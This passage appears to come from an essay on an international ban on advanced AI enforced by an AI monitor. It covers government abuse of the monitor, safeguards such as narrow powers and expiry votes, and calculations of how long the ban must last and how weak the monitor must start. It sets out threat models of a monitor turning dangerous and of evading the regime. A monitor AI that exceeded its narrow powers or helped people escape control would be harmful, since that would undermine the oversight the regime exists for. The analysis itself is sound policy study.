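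The ban would also make capable AI more valuable to whoever still had it. If everyone else is allowed only weak models, the officials who control a research judge have an advantage over everyone, including their own legislature. They could use it to stay in power, or decide that they can be trusted with superintelligence and order the monitor to help build it. The ban could then lead to the same extreme concentration of power in a government that Scher and colleagues fear in a company.

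Scher and colleagues propose joint international control, narrow powers and transparency to protect against abuse. For a monitor, narrow powers could mean a fixed list of questions that it may answer, with no access to records unrelated to AI. Investigators would have to request anything else separately. They might find fewer violations as a result, since a suspicious phone call or journey can be useful evidence. These limits also work only as long as the government obeys them or other states can see that it doesn't.

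OpenAI has a rule that could help with transparency. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides. In an international regime, a group from several countries would have to make that decision, because a government that was misusing its monitor wouldn't disclose that.

An expiry date that forced officials to win a new vote every five years to keep the monitor running would put some limit on abuse, which could no longer continue simply because nobody had ended it. But a government that had already used the monitor against its opponents might also control the vote. And although other states could watch that government switch off the data centre, they couldn't verify that it had deleted every copy of the weights.

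### How long the regime would have to last

Goertzel wanted his guardian to stay in charge for 200 years, a number he called "somewhat arbitrary" and chose for convenience. Yudkowsky and Soares give no end date for a monitoring regime, but on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that it shouldn't last forever even if it could. They think permanently holding humanity at its present level would probably require draconian control of what people think and do, and would be a poor choice even if it didn't.

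Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time a ban would provide to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. Researchers have so far relied on trial and error, which doesn't work if the first failure is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people so smart that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it would. Such people might be able to build a superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

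That plan sets a rough minimum length for the ban. A child born next year with enhanced intelligence would take about 25 to 30 years to become a researcher, though a treatment for adults might work sooner. Enhanced researchers could also end the ban by evading it. They would need less help from a stolen monitor, so unless all of them supported the regime, enhancement would lower the capability at which a monitor becomes dangerous.

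The length of the ban has a very large effect on how weak the monitor must be at the start. Suppose the regime never upgrades its monitor, but secret research keeps lowering the danger level. The danger level must then start at

2<sup>(length of the ban ÷ time for the danger level to halve)</sup>

times the monitor's capability, or the monitor will become dangerous before the ban ends. The table shows this margin for three rates of decline. The last column shows how large a yearly risk of disaster the regime could accept if it wanted to keep the total risk to 10%.

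| Length of ban | Danger level halves every 2.5 years | Every 10 years | Every 50 years | Yearly risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.05% |
| 30 years | 4,096 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.35% |
| 200 years | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 million | 16 | 0.05% |

A fourfold margin would be enough for ten years unless the danger level fell quickly. For 30 years, it would be enough only if the level fell at the slowest rate. Even at that rate, Goertzel's 200 years would need a sixteenfold margin. His guardian would start above the danger level, so it would instead need an extremely low yearly risk of its goals failing.

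A sixteenfold margin is useless if it leaves the monitor too weak to find anything. A shorter ban needs a smaller margin, so it allows a more capable monitor, but only if the ban ends on time. If governments announce a ten-year ban and extend it twice by ten years each time, the margin has to last 30 years, and they would have needed a weaker monitor from the start.

If the ban has a firm end date, states and companies can stockpile chips and train researchers beforehand, then start racing the day it ends. Goertzel's guardian would hand over control to a more intelligent AI whether or not people had found a safe way to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares would wait until people were ready, which is safer in principle but sets no limit on how long the monitor has to stay safe.

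The regime might also end early because of a discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a partial understanding of existing models would let people build much cheaper AI long before they understood enough to align it. A leading member could leave the agreement, or a new government could decide that the danger had been exaggerated. If all these causes together had a 2% chance of ending the regime each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years and about a 2% chance of lasting 200.
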